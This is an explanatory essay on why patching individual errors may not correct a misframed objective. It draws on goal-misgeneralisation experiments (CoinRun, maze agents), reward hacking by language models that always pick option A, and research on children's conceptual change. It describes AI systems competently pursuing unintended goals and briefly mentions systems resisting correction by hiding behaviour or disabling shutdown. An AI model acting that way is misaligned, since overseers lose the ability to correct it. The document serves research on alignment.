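# Why correcting individual mistakes may not fix a misunderstood objective

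## What it means to misunderstand an objective, and why correction might fail

Training sometimes leaves a machine-learning system with a different task from the one its developers had in mind. For example, developers may want a game-playing program to collect a coin and end up with one that runs to the right-hand side of the screen. As long as the coin is always on the right, the two programs look the same. When the difference shows, developers usually correct the particular outputs that went wrong. Those corrections may change the task the system carries out, or they may only add exceptions to it. Similarly, a pupil may fix the answer that lost marks and repeat the mistake in the next exercise.

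### How developers train a system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how modern AI systems are usually trained. A modern system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights to improve outputs that are wrong, so the network ends up following a rule that nobody has written down.

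Developers first pre-train language models, the networks behind chatbots, on billions or trillions of pieces of content, then fine-tune them on a smaller, targeted set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the outputs they want. In reinforcement learning, they supply only a score that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, or from people who judge which outputs they prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many developers continue fine-tuning after release to address problems that appear in use.

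All of these methods give feedback on outputs. An example gives the right output for one input, and a reward scores one attempt, but neither describes the task. Local correction here means feedback on one output or one kind of case that doesn't explain what the task is. A patch is a rule, penalty or training example that developers add to stop one kind of bad behaviour they have observed.

### Slips, gaps and misframed objectives

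A wrong output can have different causes. In a slip, the learner has the right task but carries it out badly. In a gap, the learner meets a case that nobody taught it. With a misframed objective, the learner competently carries out a wrong task that happens to fit every training case. A learner's "framing" is its understanding of what the task is, which determines its behaviour in many separate cases.

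*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between poor execution and pursuing the wrong task. It describes an agent (a program that acts in an environment) that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, unknown to it at the start of each round. In training, the agent earned reward only for the correct order, and it learned to follow a partner bot that visited the spheres in that order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. When they instead swapped the partner for one that used a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle. It kept collecting penalties and scored worse than if it had done nothing, even though its recent rewards were part of its input.

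Shah and colleagues call this second failure goal misgeneralisation. The system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Their definition applies when the behaviour can be viewed as doing some other task well and the system could do the intended task after a little tuning. It doesn't require a goal to be written inside the network, so a framing in this sense is primarily a pattern in behaviour.

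Gaps in knowledge and misframings are separate problems in people too. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collects questions from people who ask for help with the wrong thing, such as how to drive in a screw with a hammer. It defines a misconception as a wrong or suboptimal but "internally coherent framing of a problem". Among real questions from the help sites Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange, 43 to 59 per cent came from people fixed on a fundamentally wrong approach, and 25 to 32 per cent from people who lacked a concept they needed. A missing concept is easy to supply, but the person with the hammer will take a tip about hammering and continue with the wrong approach.

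More practice reduces slips and another lesson fills a gap in knowledge, but greater competence can make matters worse when a system has misunderstood its objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans using one component to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. If the scores are biased, better predictions make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

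### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns reward. A computer generates the levels, so an agent can practise on a practically endless supply and can't succeed by memorising them.

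Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward in training, and the second was apparently easier to learn.

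An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the size of the failure is hard to judge from scores alone. In a later replication in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, while a crude program that pressed right and jumped at random got it in 55.5 per cent. They attributed the difference to the agent's skill at dealing with monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

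Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. A share of 2 per cent greatly reduced the failure, and higher shares reduced it further. This is the best-known evidence that a few well-chosen cases can settle what the task is. But the researchers trained a separate agent for each share, with the random-coin levels mixed in among the ordinary ones. The experiment therefore shows how to prevent a misframed objective, but not whether the same levels would repair an agent that had already learned to run right.

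The 2 per cent figure is not general either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games in which a mouse could learn a wrong goal, and varied the share of levels that separate the wrong goal from the right one. In one game, ordinary training produced the intended behaviour once that share reached about 1 per cent; in the other two it took about 10 per cent. Rare separating levels may fail to correct the goal because they have little effect on the average return. If returns in each level range from 0 to 1 and a share α of levels are separating, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, so at most α on average. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best achievable, and α is no larger than ε, training can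 end with that agent and be counted as successful.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports a failure in language models similar to the one in CoinRun. The models were trained on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A, and every reward was accurate. On new problems with shuffled options, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and was right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent when the same model was trained on shuffled options. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and then picked A anyway, so they could still do the maths but had learned a different task. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly kept solving the problems under the same training, even though the same shortcut was available to them.

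### Treating means as ends

In these experiments the reward was right, but the learner inferred the wrong task from it. The reward itself can also reflect a misunderstanding when developers have a system learn it from people's choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, an assistant that mistakes this means for an end will cook her more vegetables, when she would welcome a healthier ice cream.

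Marklund and colleagues construct a case where this seemingly mild mistake has the worst possible result. An agent moves between three states. The common state gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. It leads to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 per step. From there the agent can reach the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The best plan is to keep moving. Suppose the learned reward assigns M/20 to the intermediate state because people value being on the way to the goal. If the agent takes a hundred steps on average to leave the common state, the full circuit earns about M/100 per step under the learned reward, while staying in the intermediate state earns M/20 per step, so the agent stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step forever, the lowest possible average.

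Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this environment. The learned reward is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the long-run value of each state, where β measures how far the learner has mixed up means and ends. For any fixed β above zero, the agent ends up with the worst average reward once M is large enough and the wait is long enough. Partial correction may therefore achieve nothing here. For example, if the mistaken credit is halved to M/40, standing still remains the better choice. The environment is a toy, chosen because the valuable state is hard to revisit and the low-reward one is easy to stay in. They expect the effect in realistic settings that share those features but have not proved it there.

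### The argument that correction leaves the framing in place

The worry about piecemeal correction can be set out as four premises.

1. The learner's errors come from one coherent framing of the task.
2. The learner can take in each correction without changing that framing.
3. An exception is cheaper to learn than a new framing.
4. The corrected cases do not cover the cases that matter.

If all four premises hold, correction removes the errors that developers have observed but leaves the framing in place, and it can produce new errors in situations nobody has checked. In CoinRun, for example, a trainer might see the agent run past a coin on a ledge and penalise it. The agent would then learn to stop at ledges like that one and otherwise run right as before. The argument depends on all four premises, and each is an empirical claim that could be false.

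Coherence (premise 1) would fail if a learner's errors were largely unrelated, so that an interpretation of the task inferred from some of them did not predict the rest. The opposing view is roughly that a misunderstanding is a loose collection of habits, which local feedback can repair one at a time. Brown and Young (2026) came close to testing this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects, most of which had never been training targets. They scored the objects for each agent using its choices in three quarters of the pairs. These scores predicted which object the agent would favour in the remaining pairs 89.7 per cent of the time, although nothing in training had required such consistency.

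The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained have two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor and critic had learned different wrong goals, so even in this textbook example, "one coherent framing" describes only the agent's behaviour, and only approximately.

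The claim that corrections leave the framing alone (premise 2) would be refuted if correcting some of the cases the framing governs also improved the others without training on them. Mishra and colleagues took the models that had learned to choose A and trained them for another 200 steps on shuffled maths problems, with mixed results. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of maths answers with sound reasoning and a wrong choice fell from 66 per cent to under 1. In two of the three training runs of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model still chose A on about 84 per cent of general-knowledge questions, no better than before the repair. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and by honest work, that model chose killing in 84 per cent of samples before the repair and 70 per cent after if killing was option A, and never if it was option B. The general-knowledge test had only 50 questions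 and the career question was a single prompt, so the exact percentages mean little, but they show that a repair can fail to extend beyond the material used for it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models in which this happens, because training changes which of several stored behaviours appears but not the behaviours themselves.

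Premise 3 is about how much learning is needed, which one could measure in examples or in the size of the change to the weights. It would be false for any learner that picks up the intended task from a handful of corrections sooner than it learns the exceptions. The 2 per cent result suggests that this can happen. With coins scattered at random, a list of exceptions would be nearly as long as the list of levels, while "go to the coin" is one rule. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues points the other way. They trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, then trained others with the cheese spread over a gradually larger region around that corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Exceptions seem easier to learn when corrections cluster near the old cases than when they are scattered. Earlier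 training also matters. Brown and Young found that an agent still sought features it had learned to seek in a first stage of training after a second stage with a different target. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent learned much less about what was new in the second. A learner that starts with the wrong framing may therefore need more evidence than one that starts with none.

The last premise fails if developers can show that their corrected cases include, or fairly represent, the ones they care about. This is hard to show. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for situations where two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere, and proves that training under such ambiguity may result in goal misgeneralisation. To remove the ambiguity, someone has to find cases where the goals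 lead to different behaviour, and a developer who has not thought of "go right" has little reason to move the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested automatic searches for levels where an agent falls far short of the best possible score. Such searches can do part of this work where a simulator and a reliable reward exist.

The failure at issue is that a system can receive a correction in full and still not learn from it, as with the maths models. None of the four premises involves a system resisting correction. A system that acts to prevent correction, by hiding its behaviour or disabling a shutdown signal, poses a separate problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) treats that problem as one of incentives, since almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep that goal.

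## Are people's misconceptions coherent theories or loose pieces?

For more than forty years, psychologists have tested the first premise, that errors come from one coherent framing, mostly by asking children about physics and astronomy. They agree that children bring mistaken ideas to school and often keep them through years of lessons, but disagree about whether those ideas form something like a theory or a large, loose collection.

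The field takes its name from conceptual change, which is learning that reorganises a person's existing concepts. Most learning only adds to them, as when a child hears that Jupiter has moons and adds that fact to the concept of a planet. But to see the ground underfoot as part of a planet, the child has to change their concept of the earth, along with their ideas about up, down and falling.

The distinction has two main sources. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget separated assimilation, in which a child fits new experience into existing ways of thinking, from accommodation, in which the ways of thinking change. In 1962, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn drew a similar line between normal science, which works within an accepted set of ideas, and the revolutions that replace them. *An Overview of Conceptual Change Theories* (Özdemir and Clark, 2007) describes how Posner and colleagues used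 both ideas in 1982 to explain why science lessons fail. They argued that learners who can solve problems with their current conception feel no need to change it, and may make only moderate changes even when it fails. If so, correcting pupils' individual mistakes may not fix the misconception behind them.

Carey (1986), in *Cognitive science and science education*, described a paradox in science teaching. People understand a text by relating it to schemata, the organised background knowledge they already have. But science teaching aims to give pupils schemata they lack, so it's unclear how they can understand the lessons.

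### Three accounts of coherence

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, holds that children's concepts belong to intuitive theories so different from adults' that the two sets of concepts don't match up one to one. According to Özdemir and Clark, she thinks such concepts change in three ways: one concept replaces another, one splits in two, or several merge. She distinguishes concepts from the beliefs that connect them, such as "people are animals". Beliefs are relatively easy to change, but concepts are harder because the surrounding theory constrains them. On this account, a teacher who corrects a pupil's wrong statement may change a belief without changing the concepts that make it up.

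Michelene Chi, a cognitive psychologist, traces misconceptions to how people sort concepts into basic kinds, which she calls ontological categories. A pupil may class heat as a substance rather than a process, or may have no suitable category for it. Someone who takes heat for a substance might expect it to leak out of things and get used up, and correcting one of those errors would leave their shared source in place. Vosniadou (2019), in *The Development of Students' Understanding of Science*, describes Chi's related idea that people tend to explain events by a single cause acting through a sequence of stages. This fails for diffusion, in which a drop of dye spreads through water because all the molecules are moving at once and none of them directs the spreading.

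Stella Vosniadou's account is the most cautious of the three. She argues that before any science lessons, children build a framework theory, a loose but fairly coherent set of assumptions they use to interpret the physical world. For example, they assume that unsupported things fall and that motion needs explaining but rest doesn't. Children aren't aware of these assumptions and don't test them as a scientist would, but the assumptions limit which explanations they can come up with, and so connect their answers to many separate questions.

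### Children's models of the earth

The best-known evidence for framework theories comes from *Mental models of the earth* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1992), which reports interviews with 60 children in Urbana, Illinois, 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades (average ages from nearly 7 to 11). Many children seemed to contradict themselves, saying that the earth is round and also that it has an edge people could fall from. Vosniadou and Brewer proposed that these children were consistently describing an earth with a shape other than a sphere.

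To check whether children's ideas about the earth were coherent, Vosniadou and Brewer worked out how a child with each possible model of the earth would answer 15 questions about its shape, including whether it has an edge and where people live. They then assigned children to the model whose predicted answers matched their own. By this method, 49 of the 60 children (82 per cent) held one clear model. The counts below come from a follow-up with the same children, *Constraints on Knowledge Acquisition* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1993).

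| Model | Children | What the child believes |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle or disc | 2 | The earth is flat and rests on more ground |
| Two earths | 8 | People live on a flat earth, and a separate round one is up in the sky |
| Hollow sphere | 12 | The earth is a ball, and people live on flat ground inside it |
| Flattened sphere | 4 | The earth is a ball with flat parts at the top and bottom, where people live |
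| Sphere | 23 | People live all around the outside |
| No clear model | 11 | |

Only two children pictured the earth as simply flat. Another 24 had what Vosniadou and Brewer call a synthetic model, a hybrid that forms when someone fits new information into an old framework that contradicts it.

Vosniadou and Brewer (1994), in *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle*, explain how the hybrids arise. A child starts by assuming that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. Then a teacher says that the earth is a ball. The child can't put people on the outside of the ball, because the ground there would curve and anyone on the underside would fall off. A child who keeps both assumptions can still accept the lesson by adding a second earth, which is round and hangs in the sky like other planets. Another child accepts that the earth itself can float in space without support, but still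 assumes that people need flat ground under them. The only place left for that ground is inside the ball, so the child puts the people there.

The child who pictures the earth as a hollow sphere now gives the right answer when asked what shape it is. The child has accepted the teacher's correction, but the answer doesn't show how the child interpreted it. The anthropologist Tim Ingold makes a similar point about Darcy, a child in the 1992 study who seemed to contradict herself about whether the earth is round. Her answers were consistent because she was using "earth" for the round thing and "ground" for the flat one.

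The children's answers about day and night offer some further support. No child who pictured a flat earth or two earths explained night by the turning of the earth or by the sun passing to its other side, while those who pictured some kind of ball usually said that the earth turns. So an assumption about shape seems to have limited what children could say about a different topic. The day-and-night models are less convincing. Vosniadou and Brewer needed eleven of them to cover 38 children, and three of the eleven fitted one child each. With that many models, some children will fit one by luck.

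### Knowledge in pieces

Andrea diSessa, who studies physics learning at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks there is no theory behind such answers. In this view, called knowledge in pieces, intuitive physics consists of hundreds or thousands of small intuitions that people pick up from everyday experience. diSessa calls them phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. Examples are that more effort gets more result, that a push makes things move, and that motion dies away. People don't explain a p-prim, because to them it is just how things happen. Particular situations bring particular p-prims to mind, and a person can hold two conflicting ones for years without thinking of both at once.

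A ball thrown straight up is a standard example. diSessa explains that in physics, gravity alone accounts for the whole flight, slowing the ball to a stop and then speeding it up on the way down. Beginners often say that the hand gives the ball an upward force, which weakens until gravity balances it at the top. The psychologist Michael McCloskey saw answers like this as evidence of an "impetus theory", in which a moving object carries an internal force that gradually runs out. In *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004) attribute such answers to about half a dozen p-prims that happen to work together in this kind of situation but often don't in others.

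They cite a study by Michael Ranney in support. Ranney asked people to predict the path of a pendulum bob released in mid-swing and of a trapeze artist who lets go in mid-swing. The physics is the same, but only 20 per cent gave matching predictions. Even among people who called the two situations fundamentally similar, only 31 per cent of the predicted paths matched. People who applied a single theory of motion ought to have given matching predictions much more often.

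A p-prim isn't exactly false. Motion, for example, does die away on most surfaces children have met. The mistake is applying the intuition where it doesn't belong, so correction means changing when it comes to mind.

### A failed replication on force

The two views conflict directly over how children understand the word "force". In 2002, Christos Ioannides and Vosniadou reported interviews with 105 Greek schoolchildren, from kindergarten to ninth grade, who answered 27 questions about whether a force acts on stones and other objects that are resting, falling, thrown or pushed. They found that 93 of the children, nearly 90 per cent, consistently used one of seven meanings of the word. Some children, for example, attributed force to anything big or heavy, and others only to moving things.

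diSessa and colleagues put ten sets of nearly identical questions to 30 American children and teenagers and expected a similar result. Only 5 of the 30 fully matched any of the seven meanings. All five fell under "gravity and other", which required little more than mentioning gravity every time. The researchers then left out the preschoolers, one of whom had put forces down to "little lobsters", and allowed everyone else two mismatches in ten. Even so, just 10 of the remaining 21 matched a meaning, and 9 of those were again in the gravity group.

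Some of the children may have had coherent ideas and answered carelessly, but carelessness explains at most part of their inconsistency. Some interview questions came up twice, and 4 of the 21 older children changed their answer to an identical question, which gives a rough measure of carelessness. Suppose a perfectly coherent child has a one-in-ten chance of slipping on each question set. That child would match all ten sets only 35 per cent of the time, so requiring perfect agreement is too strict. But the child would have at most two mismatches 93 per cent of the time, and fewer than half of the real children had so few. Given such slips, the Greek children's answers look surprisingly consistent, perhaps because Ioannides and Vosniadou accepted several different answers as fitting the same meaning.

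The children might also have held coherent meanings that nobody had thought of. diSessa and colleagues checked for these by comparing the children's answers with each other. If about 90 per cent of the children had each held one of seven meanings, at least 39 pairs should have agreed closely, but only 11 did. Eleven is far more than the 0.02 pairs expected from random answers, and is roughly what 15 to 20 different meanings would produce among 30 people.

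In a second part of the study, the researchers asked about situations that the seven meanings treat as alike. Twelve of 18 children said that the forces on a ball moving in a circle differ depending on whether it is on the end of a string or inside a curved tube, and those who ranked the forces thought the string's was stronger. When one block leaned on another, seven of the eight children questioned in the gravity group described the forces differently depending on which block was leaning, although leaning plays no part in the meaning they supposedly held. The eight children gave seven different patterns of answers. So even children who had been classed as consistent on the first questions differed from one another on the new ones.

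This is strong evidence against the claim that seven meanings capture what children think about force, but weaker evidence against coherence in general. The researchers scored whether children saw a force, what kind it was and which was bigger, but not their explanations, which were often too vague to score. An earlier study by Anderson and colleagues found that students' predictions about motion shifted with context while their explanations stayed fairly consistent. Children's explanations may therefore be more coherent than their answers.

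### Did the questions create the models of the earth?

Nobes, Moore and colleagues (2003), in *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community*, made a similar challenge to the earth studies. They interviewed 167 children aged 4 to 8 in East London, about half from Gujarati families and half white. The children chose a model of the earth from a plastic ball, a ball with a flat top and a disc, rather than drawing it. They then said whether they could fall off the edge of the world, whether people can live all over it, and whether the sky is all around or only on top.

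The four questions have 24 possible combinations of answers, because one question has three possible answers and the others have two each. If children hold a few definite models, most should give one of a few combinations. If their knowledge is in fragments, their answer to one question should be independent of their answers to the others. For example, if the shares of correct answers to the four questions are 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, about 10 per cent of children should get all four right (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4).

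Of the 162 children with complete answers, 35.8 per cent gave a combination that fitted one of Vosniadou and Brewer's models. About 31.2 per cent would be expected to do so by chance, and the difference was not statistically significant. Three quarters of the children who fitted a model had answered everything correctly. One child gave the full set of flat-earth answers, and nobody used both the ball and the disc to show two earths.

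Nobes and colleagues argue that the 82 per cent in the original study came largely from its method. Young children draw solid objects badly, so a child who knows that the earth is a ball may still draw something flat. In another study by the same group, children's drawings looked much like the ones from Illinois but bore little relation to the plastic models the same children chose. Some of the original questions also overlapped, so a child who has said that the earth has no edge is unlikely to say that people can fall off it.

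Nobes and colleagues' most serious criticism is that the method was circular. Vosniadou and Brewer adjusted their list of models after looking at the children's answers, then used the list to classify the same answers, and allowed each child one answer that contradicted the model. Nobes and colleagues show that if they had called the six most common combinations of answers in their own data "models", they could have reported that 77 per cent of the children were consistent, which is almost exactly the percentage expected by chance alone.

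Later studies support the same conclusion. In *Is the world round or flat?*, researchers gave 59 children aged 6 to 8 and 33 adults a full range of possible answers, and even the youngest children preferred the scientific ones. Nobes and Panagiotaki (2009) found in *Mental models or methodological artefacts?* that adults also give "naïve" responses to the test designed for children. Few adults can believe that people live inside a hollow earth, so some of the strange answers probably reflect how people interpret the questions.

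The London results don't rule out hybrids, however. Among the 4- and 5-year-olds, 63 per cent chose the ball but only 31 per cent said that the sky is all around it, so at least three in ten accepted a round earth with the sky only on top. These children may be fitting the ball into an old framework, or they may have learned one fact and not the other. Either way, learning that the earth is round had not corrected their other ideas about it. The youngest group's answers also differed most from the pattern expected by chance, which the researchers read as a possible sign of modest coherence.

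### Vosniadou's replies

The use of drawings can't explain all of children's mistaken models of the earth. In a 1996 study, Samarapungavan, Vosniadou and Brewer had children in India make the earth out of clay and choose between ready-made models. The researchers still found hollow spheres and flat discs, but no double earths, so that hybrid, at least, may be partly a product of drawing.

More broadly, Vosniadou points out that most of the evidence for knowledge in pieces comes from secondary-school pupils, university students and adults, who have all had science lessons, whereas the framework theory describes children before those lessons. She expects to find fragments afterwards. In *Reframing the Classical Approach to Conceptual Change*, Vosniadou (2011) argues that piecemeal teaching causes them, because students add scientific facts mechanically to a structure that contradicts those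 facts, which destroys whatever coherence the structure had.

She also argues that p-prims can't exist without a framework. To form the intuition that more effort produces a greater result, a child must already distinguish living things from objects and know that effort usually comes from living things. A collection of p-prims could therefore rest on shared, unstated assumptions.

These replies make her theory more plausible but also harder to refute. If consistent answers show a framework and inconsistent ones show a framework damaged by teaching, few results could count against it. Nobes, Frede and Panagiotaki (2022) note that the theory treats even seemingly inconsistent explanations as expressions of an underlying model. The 4-year-olds in London had hardly begun school, though they had presumably heard that the world is round. In the Greek data, diSessa and colleagues found that six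 of the 30 fourth-graders had mixed meanings, but none of the ninth-graders did. If teaching breaks up a framework, the oldest pupils should have been the least consistent.

### What each view predicts about correction

If misconceptions are loose pieces, a teacher can adjust them one at a time, sometimes quickly. diSessa and colleagues describe an experiment in which Brown and Clement got students to see "springiness" in objects where they normally miss it. The change took about 20 minutes and lasted. The students already had the intuition and only had to learn that it applied in more places.

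If misconceptions are loose pieces, correcting them would still take a lot of work, because there is no reason to expect a correction in one context to carry over to another. Özdemir and Clark, who lean towards the pieces view, warn that replacing single misconceptions may work in only a limited number of contexts and may not change how pupils interpret the world outside the classroom. A child who learns the right answer for a ball on a string may need a separate lesson for a ball in a tube.

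On the framework view, changing one deep assumption should improve many answers together, while a correction that leaves the assumption in place should produce a hybrid of the old belief and the new fact. The new error should also be predictable. If a child believes that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall, we can guess that a child told "the earth is round" may picture a hollow ball with people standing on flat ground inside it. On the pieces view, the next error depends more on the details of the next question.

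Vosniadou and Irini Skopeliti tested the prediction about hybrids in 2017 by giving primary-school children a text with the scientific explanation of day and night. Vosniadou reports that many of the children who started with an everyday explanation either ignored the text or formed a new misconception. Some of the new misconceptions were synthetic models that were more or less coherent. Others just put two explanations side by side, such as that night comes because the sun goes behind the mountains and also because the earth moves. The study supports the claim that learners can turn a correct statement into an error when it is incompatible with their existing ideas. It also shows that the result is often a patchwork of explanations, as one would expect on the pieces view.

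### Where the two sides agree

Neither side now defends the extreme version of its view. diSessa and colleagues write that students' ideas are "not random and chaotic", though not strongly systematic either. Vosniadou calls framework theories loose and narrow, and accepts that p-prims may exist within them. According to Özdemir and Clark, both sides also agree that people draw their first ideas about the physical world from everyday experience, that these ideas affect what they take from lessons, and that many of the ideas survive ordinary teaching. Both expect change to be slow.

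Both sides also now agree that old and new ideas can exist side by side. Advocates of knowledge in pieces always expected this, and Vosniadou now accepts it because of newer experiments. In one of them, Kelemen and colleagues found that even professional scientists, when rushed, tended to endorse purpose-based explanations of natural phenomena. A correct answer given without time pressure is therefore poor evidence that the earlier idea has gone.

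How coherent people's ideas are seems to depend on the person and the subject. *Exploring sources of variation in studies of knowledge structure coherence* (Clark et al., 2014) compared how students in two Turkish cities understood the meaning of force. Earlier studies had found differences in coherence between every city and country they examined. This one found no difference between the two cities, but it did find differences by grade level and academic major. Özdemir and Clark suggest that the subject matters as well. diSessa developed his view in mechanics, where children have pushed, dropped and thrown things all their lives, and Vosniadou developed hers largely in astronomy, where they have little first-hand experience. A child who has never seen the earth from outside has to work out most answers from a few general assumptions, which may be enough to make the answers consistent. The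 same child could then have a coherent framework for thinking about the earth but only loose pieces of knowledge about force.

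## Are a trained model's errors coherent?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thirty times without it remembering earlier attempts, whereas a child would remember the question after hearing it once or twice. The model's answers may differ because it picks its words partly at random. Researchers can therefore test the first premise on a model by comparing its wrong answers, which should agree with one another if the model is competently carrying out the wrong task.

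### Splitting error into bias and variance

The best-known test comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. To tell these apart, they use a standard tool from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 when the average answer is right and all the error comes from variance.

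The simplest version for multiple-choice questions uses the Brier score, which treats an answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option. If A is correct, the right list is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that answers B has the list (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared differences add up to 2, so every wrong answer has an error of 2. Two models that each answer correctly in 10 per cent of samples both have an average error of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but that error can split differently.

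| | Same wrong answer every time | Wrong answers spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples on A, B, C, D | 0.1, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Squared bias | 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 | 0.9² + 3 × 0.3² = 1.08 |
| Variance | 1.8 − 1.62 = 0.18 | 1.8 − 1.08 = 0.72 |
| Error-incoherence | 10% | 40% |

Suppose two models make mistakes on multiple-choice questions where A is correct. One keeps choosing B, while the other's errors are scattered across B, C and D. Only the first looks as if it has a misframed objective. B, C and D are equally wrong, so something must make it favour B, perhaps a rule such as "choose the longest option". The second model favours no wrong answer, so its errors don't suggest that it is doing some other task.

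If a model's only wrong answer is B, its error-incoherence equals the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a trainer penalises B until the model chooses it in 10 per cent of samples instead of 90. Error-incoherence then rises from 10 to 90 per cent, although every remaining error is B. A patch that makes a misframed objective show up less often can therefore make the errors look less coherent without changing their cause.

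### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models in mid-2025, and the openly available Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question. Their main results use a version of the split based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The Brier version gave similar patterns.

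The researchers' most consistent finding is that errors became less coherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

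How the consistency of errors changes with model size depends on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model took to answer them. On the easy questions, larger models made more consistent errors. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance at every difficulty, but on hard questions variance fell more slowly than bias. Gemma 3 models roughly followed this pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models didn't.

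Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. But every training example came from an optimiser heading for the lowest point, so the networks had little chance to learn a different goal, such as "go right".

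They therefore predict that advanced AI's failures on hard tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the first premise is false for many of the errors that matter most, and trainers will often have no coherent misunderstanding to correct.

### Does inconsistency rule out a wrong goal?

The prediction quickly drew objections. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), pointed out that error-incoherence is a ratio and doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as extremely incoherent while almost never failing. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that the measure describes only the make-up of the errors, and that failures without a consistent goal would still be less worrying. The revised summary by Hägele and colleagues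 calls the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence "inconsistent". In the comments on RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

The finding about reasoning length may also have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can plausibly justify more of the options than a short one. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the questions work, whichever model answered them.

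The larger difficulty is inferring goals from answers. The first premise is about consistency across different questions, but error-incoherence measures consistency across repeated answers to the same question. A model that had memorised a hundred wrong dates would repeat each one perfectly, so its error-incoherence would be zero even if the errors had nothing in common. It would be better to test whether some of a model's errors predict the others, as Brown and Young did with the choices of their maze agents.

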